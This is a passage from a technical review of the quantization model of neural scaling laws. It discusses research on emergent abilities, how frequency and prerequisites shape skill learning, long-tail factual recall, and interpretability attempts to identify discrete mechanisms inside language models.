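Sudden improvements on benchmarks gave the quantization model much of its appeal. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these improvements come largely from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 70 percent of the time scores 3 percent. At 90 percent per token it scores 35 percent, and at 98 percent it scores 82 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Metrics that give partial credit or use the probability of the right answer show smoother improvement.

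The argument is a good reason not to infer quanta from a steep benchmark curve. It is a weaker objection to the quantization model itself, because the model also predicts smooth curves for many tasks. Michaud and colleagues expect gradual improvement when the quanta a task requires are spread widely along the Q Sequence, and sudden improvement when the task depends on a single quantum or on several with similar ranks.

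Smooth metrics can also mislead. On a multiple-choice question, a small model may give each of the four listed answers a probability of 1 percent and spread the rest over irrelevant continuations. As it improves, it learns that the answer will be one of the four and gives each 25 percent. This is a real improvement, which lowers its loss on the right answer from 6.6 bits to 2 bits, but the model still cannot identify the right answer. Doing so is a different skill that may appear later and suddenly, when the probability of the right answer rises above the others.

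In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested both the metric and the role of chance. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

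Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously. The runs still fell into two groups, so the clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. This clustering is stronger evidence of discrete learning than a single steep curve, but it concerns the highest token loss in each answer, whereas scaling laws describe average loss.

The researchers then took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways. They trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some copies still scored close to zero, while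 the others scored at least 25 percent, the score for guessing. Above 20 percent, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. The copies trained on the 10 percent mixture also formed two clusters when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters had no failing cluster at 10 percent.

The discrete skill in the Qwen experiment was mainly the answer format, and there is no similar evidence for how the models acquired the subject knowledge. The quantization model is about loss on text like the training text, whereas the two clusters in the addition experiment concern how a network extends its training to longer inputs. Even one-layer models, which never managed the longer sums, were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. Together, the experiments show that a network can learn some skills in an all-or-nothing way, and that which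 runs learn them depends partly on luck.

### Steps hidden inside a smooth loss

If most tokens are polygenic, researchers need a way to separate the effects of different skills on the loss for the same token. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for this called POLCA. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each parameter. POLCA selects directions in which the loss surface is most sharply curved and estimates how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement along each direction. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

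Kangaslahti's team first applied POLCA to a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Digits that involve a carry depend on two skills, ordinary addition and carrying. When the team grouped digits by their whole loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions and did not separate digits with a carry from those without. At most 51 percent of the digits in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in the highest POLCA group. About a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, but none of the groups based on whole loss curves did.

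A model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, gave similar but less exact results. Of the 26 directions the team kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that fitted a simple grammatical description. For example, one group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups showed sudden changes along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly.

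Finding steps this way does not establish that the skills are discrete, because one can divide a smooth curve into steps in many ways. The carry result is more persuasive, since the researchers recovered a skill they already knew about without using it to form the groups. But the 97 percent figure is for the best group, and the result depends on the choice of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. The method is also resource-intensive because it requires frequent snapshots of training, and they have used it only on small models. Still, it makes the idea of polygenic tokens less arbitrary by showing, in one case, that a researcher can pick out the separate contributions.

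Other changes barely affect the loss when they happen. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers separately on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. On six of them, as computing power increased, the loss of the best model at each level fell slowly or not at all over a wide range, then quickly. The loss is a continuous measure, so these drops are not the artefact that Schaeffer's team described.

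Naidu's team then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. On addition tasks, the probes could detect the carries in the early part of a sum before the loss dropped. The team calls such representations quiet features. To check whether the networks used them, the team removed the direction that a probe had identified. In a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing a quiet feature for one of the input bits made no difference in 16-bit addition, though it did in longer sums.

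Quiet features do not fit easily with the strict form of QH1. If the representation of the carry is a quantum, its value depends on other quanta, because it barely reduces the loss until the rest of the procedure is in place. If only the complete procedure is a quantum, a network can have part of one. The carry's small effect on its own agrees with Nanda and Lieberum's suggestion that the parts of a circuit are of little use without one another. Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features became harder to detect in the models trained with the most computing power. They did not investigate why, but those models may represent the same information differently. If so, a better network does not simply add pieces to what a weaker one has.

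### The weak quanta hypothesis

The original hypothesis can accommodate all these findings. Its defenders can attribute a gradual curve to many quanta and an abrupt one to a single quantum. They can say that runs with different seeds learned different quanta near the limit of their capacity, and that a quiet feature is an unfinished part of a larger quantum. In the 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could falsify the original hypothesis. This is because the definition of a quantum doesn't specify how much one contains or how many can help with one token. If quanta can be arbitrarily small and numerous, a description in terms of quanta can match continuous learning arbitrarily closely.

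Michaud therefore proposes a "weak quanta hypothesis". The scaling law itself shows how much such a weakening can give up. Suppose that a network learns each quantum gradually, and that the fraction of its benefit still missing after *D* examples is some function *g* of *Dp*<sub>*k*</sub>, the number of examples that have used it. The reducible loss is then proportional to the sum over all quanta of

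*p*<sub>*k*</sub> × *g*(*Dp*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Under QH3, this sum falls with the same exponent that the original model gives for data. An abrupt threshold is one possible choice of *g*, but any function that starts at 1 and falls faster than the loss also works. The derivation requires many separate pieces with the right frequencies, but a network can learn each one gradually.

The quantization hypothesis can be tested even if models learn each piece gradually. Michaud and colleagues began with the hope that large models can be broken into parts, only a few of which matter for any given prediction. If so, removing certain parts should raise the loss sharply on the tokens that need them and hardly at all on others. The approximation theory gives no reason to expect this, because in that theory extra parameters improve predictions everywhere. Whatever the shape of the loss curve, it would count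 against even a gradual version of the hypothesis if researchers repeatedly found that removing any part of a language model did similar damage to its predictions on unrelated text.

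## Does frequency decide what a model learns, and when?

In the simplest version of the quantization model, a network learns the most frequently used quanta first. Nobody can yet list the quanta in ordinary text, let alone count how often each one is needed. Facts are easier to study because researchers can count the training documents that mention them.

### Facts in the long tail

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of general-knowledge questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested BLOOM, a family of openly available language models, without letting the models look anything up. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly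 when there were roughly ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were roughly 10,000.

Rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so the team also tested whether removing relevant documents lowers accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few.

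Accuracy climbed gradually as the number of matched documents rose over several orders of magnitude. If every fact needed the same number of documents, accuracy would have jumped at that number. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because the counts were rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 matched documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Such noise would make a jump look gradual, and so would a threshold that differs from fact to fact.

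Later work confirms the link with frequency and shows that model size matters too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined a model from another open family, OLMo, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, and reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts factual recall with a formula that combines topic frequency and model size, and recall improves with both. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that a model with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the data. Extra passes add exposures, so capacity must have been the limit, as the quantization model predicts for a network with too few parameters.

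Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM results that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. That estimate now looks far too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it can recall directly, without reasoning first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the popular facts tested and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. But it could directly recall only 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored, and the gap between popular and rare facts was much wider for recall than for storage. Frequency still matters in such a model, but mainly for whether the model can recall a fact it has stored. A string of ones and zeros for learned and unlearned quanta leaves out the difference between storing a fact and recalling it, unless recalling a fact when a question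 is worded in a new way counts as a separate quantum.

### Why rare cases are worth memorising

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner that ignored rare cases would lose a lot of accuracy if the data had a long tail. Feldman defined a model as having memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the whole dataset but probably wouldn't if that example were left out.

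Suppose a million labelled photographs include 200,000 that are each the only picture of their kind. In a long-tailed distribution, a kind that appears once in a million examples often has a true frequency of about one in a million. If that holds for all 200,000 kinds, together they will account for about a fifth of new photographs, and a model that hasn't memorised the rare examples may get all of those wrong. Without a long tail, most one-off examples would be flukes whose true frequency is far lower, and memorising them would gain almost nothing. Some of the 200,000 will also be mislabelled. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that a model cannot distinguish these from useful rare examples during training, so it has to memorise the errors as well to learn the useful ones.

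Feldman's theorem concerns the best achievable accuracy in classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. Still, the argument gives reason to question the quantization model's assumption of a fixed threshold of τ examples per quantum. If τ were in the hundreds, a network would miss exactly the part of the tail that Feldman shows is worth learning.

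Experiments suggest that the threshold is not fixed. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and recorded how many presentations each sequence needed before the network memorised it. In 12-layer models, the number fell with the sequence's rank *k* as about *k*<sup>−0.7</sup>. A sequence ten times further down the list appears a tenth as often but needs only a fifth as many presentations, so the network takes about twice as long to memorise it, rather than the ten times as long that a fixed threshold would imply. When the training data changed to new sequences, networks needed fewer presentations than before for sequences of the same rank, apparently because learning the earlier sequences had made the later ones easier to learn. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences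 after seeing them once.

### How larger models retain rare tasks

Training on other tasks may erase what a network has learned about a rare task before that task appears again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this effect first in a simple mathematical setting, where a network of limited width learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of features of different strengths. They proved that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

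This rule ranks individual features, not whole tasks. Suppose one task makes up half of the examples and another makes up 0.25 percent, and the strength of the *j*-th feature is 1/*j*<sup>2</sup> in both. The network will keep 14 features of the common task before it keeps any of the rare one. A small network therefore uses its capacity on the finer details of common tasks.

Huang and colleagues also showed why a small network fails to learn a rare task even with unlimited examples. Until the network has fully learned the common tasks, training on them keeps changing the parameters that the rare task needs. In one experiment, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missing examples in a single batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next one, while wide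 networks kept part of it and built on it.

The team then inserted invented tasks into ordinary text and trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. Larger models learned this task at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and they could also compare pairs they had not seen in training. Spacing mattered again. At the same overall frequency, inserting 100 examples once every 100 batches gave a higher loss than inserting one example in every batch.

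These results support one part of the quantization model, that larger models learn rarer things in addition to what smaller models learn. They also show that average frequency alone is not enough to predict learning, because the gaps between appearances matter too, and how much they hurt learning depends on model size. The evidence from language models covers only two invented tasks, and Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations of why larger models learn more.

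### Facts and procedures

What to count is less obvious for reasoning than for facts. A model can solve a sum that never appeared in its training data, so the number of documents containing that sum may hardly matter.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which training documents influence a model's answers. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they ranked a sample of 5 million training documents using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the probability of an answer would change if one document had a different weight in training.

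The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30 percent of those put to the larger one. Answers to the reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, and linear equations, appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain many of these answers. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in documents that did not rank highly.

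The influential documents for reasoning questions often contained worked solutions to similar problems with different numbers. For every slope question, at least one of the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such overlap.

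The study therefore counts against using the frequency of an exact question as a guide to reasoning, but it fits the quantization model's definition of use frequency. A procedure's use frequency covers every token the procedure helps to predict, so solving an unfamiliar sum can depend on very common quanta. In practice, nobody can determine this frequency simply by counting documents.

The sample was a small fraction of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so clearly relevant. They also tested only kinds of mathematics that the models could already do well.

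### Learning times and the domino effect

The original model assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so a skill ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks whose frequencies differed by a factor of ten. The rarer task took only about twice as long. The network made little progress on the rarer task until it had learned the common one, and then learned the rarer one quickly. The team call this pattern the domino effect.

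Their explanation involves the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the network learns a rare skill, which contributes little to the gradient, slowly throughout training. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Until the network has learned a common skill, that skill determines nearly all of these directions. Its contribution then fades, and the full-sized steps go towards learning the rare skill. Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, falls between the two.

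Liu, Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in a formula. Let *u*<sub>*i*</sub> be the part of skill *i* that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Then

d*u*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = −η × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *N*<sub>0</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the skill's frequency, η sets the overall speed and *N*<sub>0</sub> represents wasted effort. The denominator is the same for every skill, so at any moment *u*<sub>*i*</sub> = *C*<sup>*p*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>, where *C* is a shared quantity that falls from 1 towards 0. A more frequent skill is therefore always further along than a rarer one. Competition between independent skills changes how long each takes but not their order.

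In the extreme case, each skill is far more common than the next, no effort is wasted, and all skills take equal time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, and the reducible loss falls with exponent α in both steps and parameters. The original model gives the smaller exponent α/(1+α) for steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that nearly equal exponents are closer to the corrected Chinchilla fit, though they don't claim the domino model fully describes real scaling. In their experiments on multitask sparse parity, the exponents changed with the optimiser's settings and tended to lie between the two predictions under the best settings.

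The effect is similar if rarer quanta need fewer examples. If the number of examples needed to learn quantum *k* is proportional to *k*<sup>−δ</sup>, the original model's algebra gives a data exponent of α/(1+α−δ), which equals α when δ equals α. With an α of 0.35, the number needed would only have to fall as *k*<sup>−0.35</sup> for the two exponents to match, half as steeply as it did for the memorised sequences. The original relation between the exponents may therefore fail because of its assumption about learning times, so its failure is not necessarily evidence against quanta.

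### Skills that depend on other skills

Prerequisites can change the order in which skills are learned. In another experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a network learned three parity tasks that were equally frequent. Two of the tasks used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits, so the network could solve it by combining the answers to the first two. It started to learn the third task just as it finished the other two. When the team replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. They also simulated a chain of three skills in which each depended on the one before, and the final skill was learned last even though it was the most frequent.

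Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark extended multitask sparse parity to such hierarchies in *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025). They found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A developer who wants only that skill may do better by adding data that doesn't use it, even though this makes the skill rarer in the training set. Something similar may happen in language models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models learned more from ordinary language, code and mathematics after training on abstract procedural data.

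In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a paper from the company Sakana AI, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) combine frequency and prerequisites in one rule. They define the demand for a quantum, *p*, as the share of examples that require it. Each training step moves the network towards the quantum by an amount proportional to *p* × *s*, where *s* measures how strongly those examples push in the right direction. Learning a quantum at distance *d* therefore takes a time proportional to *d*/(*ps*). They call *d*/*s* the conditional complexity, κ, because it depends on what the network has already learned. The network next learns the quantum with the highest priority, *p*/κ. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can calculate *x*<sup>8</sup> by squaring three times, so *x*<sup>8</sup> has a much lower conditional complexity for that network than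 for one starting from nothing.

Suppose a parent skill has a complexity of 1, and a child skill has a complexity of 3 before the network learns the parent and 1 afterward. If the child is twice as common as the parent, its initial priority is two thirds of the parent's, so the network learns the parent first. If the child is five times as common, its initial priority is higher than the parent's, so the network learns the child without learning the parent first.

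Minniti and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in tasks called hierarchical sparse parity. The answer to a root task is the parity of two bits. The answer to a child task is the NAND of the parity of its own two bits and the answer to its parent task. NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The networks received the bits and a label for the task, but no information about the hierarchy. When children were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 parent–child pairs, pooled from three networks. They learned the child first in 7 pairs when it was twice as common as its parent and in 73 when it was five times as common. The networks could learn a common child task directly, so the hierarchy in the data did not force them to learn its parent first.

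A mechanism's complexity can also matter more than the number of tasks that need it. In a further run, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of one bit of its own and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. On the task examined most closely, the network had largely learned the private bit by step 750 but the shared parity only by step 12,550, although eight tasks needed the parity. In between, the loss on that task stayed near half a bit, the level expected when a network has learned only one of the two inputs to NAND.

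When tasks vary little in complexity, frequency predicts learning time well. Among 64 independent two-bit parities, frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80, and repeat runs gave values between −0.63 and −0.77. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level of depth added only about 14 percent to it. This result is much closer to the original assumption than the domino effect is, so the relation between frequency and learning time evidently varies with the task and the training set-up.

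The weak point of the priority rule is conditional complexity. If researchers infer a skill's conditional complexity from how long the skill took to learn, the rule is true by definition. It makes a prediction only when they can estimate complexity beforehand, as they can for parities with different numbers of bits. Nobody knows how to do this for language, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural text.

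The original model assumed that use frequencies follow a power law. A hierarchy in which specialised skills branch off from general ones may help to explain why they do. Suppose each level of the hierarchy contains ρ times as many quanta as the level above, and each quantum is needed β times less often. Minniti and colleagues show that use frequencies then fall roughly as *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, with α + 1 equal to log β / log ρ. If the number of quanta doubles at each level and each is needed 2.5 times less often, α is about 0.32.

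### The order of learning in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether real language models learn skills in a common order. They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested training snapshots of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task.

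Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to letters, changes to word forms, and then translation. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word, which may be easier within some larger tasks than on its own.

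This agreement depends on the fixed threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues also recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. By that measure, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and it was below 0.1 for some pairs. They argue that the relative measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. But with the fixed threshold, the team placed all the tasks a model never mastered together at the end of its order. Failing the same hard tasks therefore raises the correlation between two models, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders. Some of the 0.81 correlation may reflect which tasks are difficult for every model.

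A shared learning order also doesn't show whether frequency or difficulty determines that order. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, learned tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber's training data was mostly natural language and Crystal's included much more code. This could be because difficulty determines the order, or because skills have similar frequencies in both datasets. Kandpal and colleagues had found that fact frequencies are very similar in separately collected datasets, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 for five English corpora, and skill frequencies may be equally similar. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the training text required each task, so their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

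They did find a sign that a model has to learn to combine skills, in addition to learning the skills themselves. For each task, they took a function vector, a summary of the model's internal activity while it performs that task, and used the similarity between these vectors to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were good when the tasks used to make them included other composites. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a composite task required only the skills of its simple tasks, the simple tasks should have been enough to predict it well.

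### What remains of the frequency order

Ordering skills by frequency can give the same result as ordering them by dependence. Every sum that requires carrying also requires adding digits, so adding digits is needed more often and should be learned first under either rule. In general, if a skill can't work without its prerequisite, predicting text requires the prerequisite at least as often as the skill.

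This argument fails when a network can learn the specialised skill without the prerequisite, as many did when the specialised task was five times as common. It also fails when the prerequisite doesn't help until the network has learned the other parts of the skill. Knowing the parity of two bits gives no information about the parity of four, so examples of the four-bit task do little to help a network learn the two-bit one. Counting those examples as uses of the two-bit skill would overstate how strongly training reinforces it.

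The strict form of QH2, in which one number determines everything a network has learned, therefore does not hold. Two networks with the same loss can have learned different skills, because one found a direct route that the other missed or had its rare examples closer together. A looser version is still plausible. Among skills of similar difficulty whose prerequisites are in place, the more common ones tend to be learned first.

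A smooth power law is compatible with quanta being learned far out of order of frequency, so it is not evidence for QH2. Suppose that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is its frequency and κ is its difficulty, and that κ varies widely. If the mix of difficult and easy quanta is the same at every rank, and extremely difficult ones are rare enough, these differences average out and the data exponent remains α/(1+α). If κ instead grows with rank as *k*<sup>δ</sup>, Minniti and colleagues' derivation gives an exponent of α/(1+α+δ).

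Predictions about a particular ability depend much more on the order in which skills are learned. Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting when a capability will appear from how often it would help predict the training text. But if a skill's conditional complexity is uncertain by a factor of ten, the amount of training it needs is uncertain by the same factor, even if its frequency is known exactly.

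## Can the separate mechanisms be found and counted inside a model?

To estimate how often a skill is needed or how hard it is to learn, we have to know where one skill ends and the next begins. Defining a quantum as an indivisible module doesn't settle this. Suppose a model continues "7, 8, 9" with "10", "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" and "Chapter 3" with "Chapter 4". It might have one mechanism for finding the next item in any ordered list, or one for numbers and another for days, or three with nothing in common. Its answers would be the same in each case. Philosophers call this a problem of individuation, and the claim that a model contains many small mechanisms is vague until someone solves it.

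The choice can also affect the theory's central number, the exponent α, so two researchers could agree about everything a network computes and still disagree about α. If a finer description splits every quantum into the same number of equal pieces, the use frequencies keep the same exponent. But if it splits the quantum at rank *k* into *k*<sup>*s*</sup> equal pieces, the pieces have ranks proportional to *k*<sup>1+*s*</sup>, and α becomes α/(1 + *s*).

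### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to find the boundaries between modules in the network. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should be large for the same parameters and point in similar directions, whereas the gradients should hardly overlap if it uses different modules.

The Quanta Discovery from Gradients method computes the gradient for each token and takes the cosine *c* of the angle between every pair of gradients. It converts each cosine into a similarity of 1 − arccos(*c*)/π, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, one half for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then groups tokens whose gradients are similar. The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance.

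Because the calculation takes a lot of computing power, the team applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90 percent. They left out tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the passage. Such tokens are very common, and in early trials the method grouped them poorly, even though this kind of copying, called induction, is probably the best understood mechanism in language models.

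Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters had an obvious theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, and the correct answers were many different numbers. Most clusters had a single repeated answer, but their examples usually shared a reason for that answer too. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later", and another of quotation marks that open a character's speech.

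If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as the quanta's use frequencies do. The Pythia parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of size against rank. Nobody knew the right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the analysis with many numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. The slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

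"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the slope, based on tests of the method on problems with known slopes. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. On simulated gradients with added noise, it was typically wrong by about 0.2. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes the parameter exponents from both Kaplan's study and the corrected Chinchilla fit. The measured slope is therefore compatible with the theory, but also with very different versions of it.

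The sample was also too small to cover the long tail of rare quanta. If α is 0.083, the quantum at rank 500 would appear about once in 10,000 randomly chosen tokens. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster. This treats every token as monogenic, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic".

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Another candidate for the quantum is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's internal activity at some layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it is active only when the text involves one identifiable thing.

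Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), trained autoencoders with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for features for particular chemical elements. Elements that people often write about tended to have their own feature even in a small autoencoder, while rarer elements had one only in a larger autoencoder or not at all. This looks very much like the Q Sequence, since more capacity brings in rarer items.

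But only the autoencoder's capacity increased. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed the same, so when a larger dictionary contained a feature for a rare element, the model had not gained any knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, the model could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. An autoencoder also has limited capacity and learns from data with a long tail, so the order in which its features appear may show what is worth storing in a dictionary of a given size, but little about how the model stores it.

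Larger dictionaries also divide features that smaller ones keep whole, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features, one of which responded mainly to digits. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither dictionary size is more correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A feature that looks like a single piece of knowledge can therefore be a combination of others, which we wouldn't expect of an indivisible unit.

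The other problem is that some information isn't represented as separate directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another, and use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle is a simple manifold, which here means a curved shape in the space of a model's possible internal states. An autoencoder can approximate a curve only with a series of features, each covering a short stretch of it. A larger dictionary can always divide the curve into shorter stretches, so the number of features doesn't measure how many things the model represents.

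This can also make the count of everything else unreliable. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses when an autoencoder gains more by covering a common manifold more finely than by adding a feature for something rare. Under some conditions, nearly all its extra capacity goes into the manifold. A dictionary with millions of features would then describe far fewer than millions of things and still miss many of the rare ones.

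### Counting characters in a line

Researchers have used both kinds of analysis to study how models predict line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old e-mails, where a new line starts when the next word would not fit. A model receives tokens, not letters, so to predict a break it has to compute how many characters each token contains, how many have appeared since the last break, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. The gradient analysis put all of this in one of its 400 clusters, which made it one candidate quantum.

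Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic later worked out how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does it through a series of geometric operations (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). In the first layers, several attention heads together add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between giving every possible count its own direction, which would use up too many dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring ones hard to tell apart.

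A sparse autoencoder turned this curve into about ten features, each active over a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Gurnee's team compare them to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

The model represents line width on a similar curve. Other attention heads rotate one curve so that it matches the other when the current line is a certain distance short of its limit. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters are left. Later layers place this estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

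The team confirmed the account by changing the model's internal count, which moved its predictions of where the line would break. They also created something like a visual illusion by inserting the characters "@@", which have a special role in files that list changes to code. The characters drew some of the heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction.

The number of quanta involved depends on how they are counted. Someone who looks at behaviour would probably count one, since the steps are useful together and the output is a single decision. Someone who counts autoencoder features would find ten for the character count alone, and more for the line width and the distance remaining. The geometric description has a few curves and a few operations on them, and Gurnee and colleagues found it simpler than the description based on features. The comparison is also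 imperfect because the cluster came from a 19-million-parameter Pythia model, which may predict line breaks more crudely. A cluster of similar gradients indicates that a model treats certain tokens alike, but it doesn't show whether the model's processing of those tokens has parts.

### Dividing up the parameters

Autoencoders describe a model's activity, but a quantum is supposed to be a piece of machinery. Parameter decomposition looks for that machinery in the network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It looks for components that each have a value for every parameter and that add up to the network's original parameters. Each component must be as simple as possible, and the network must need as few of them as possible on any given input.

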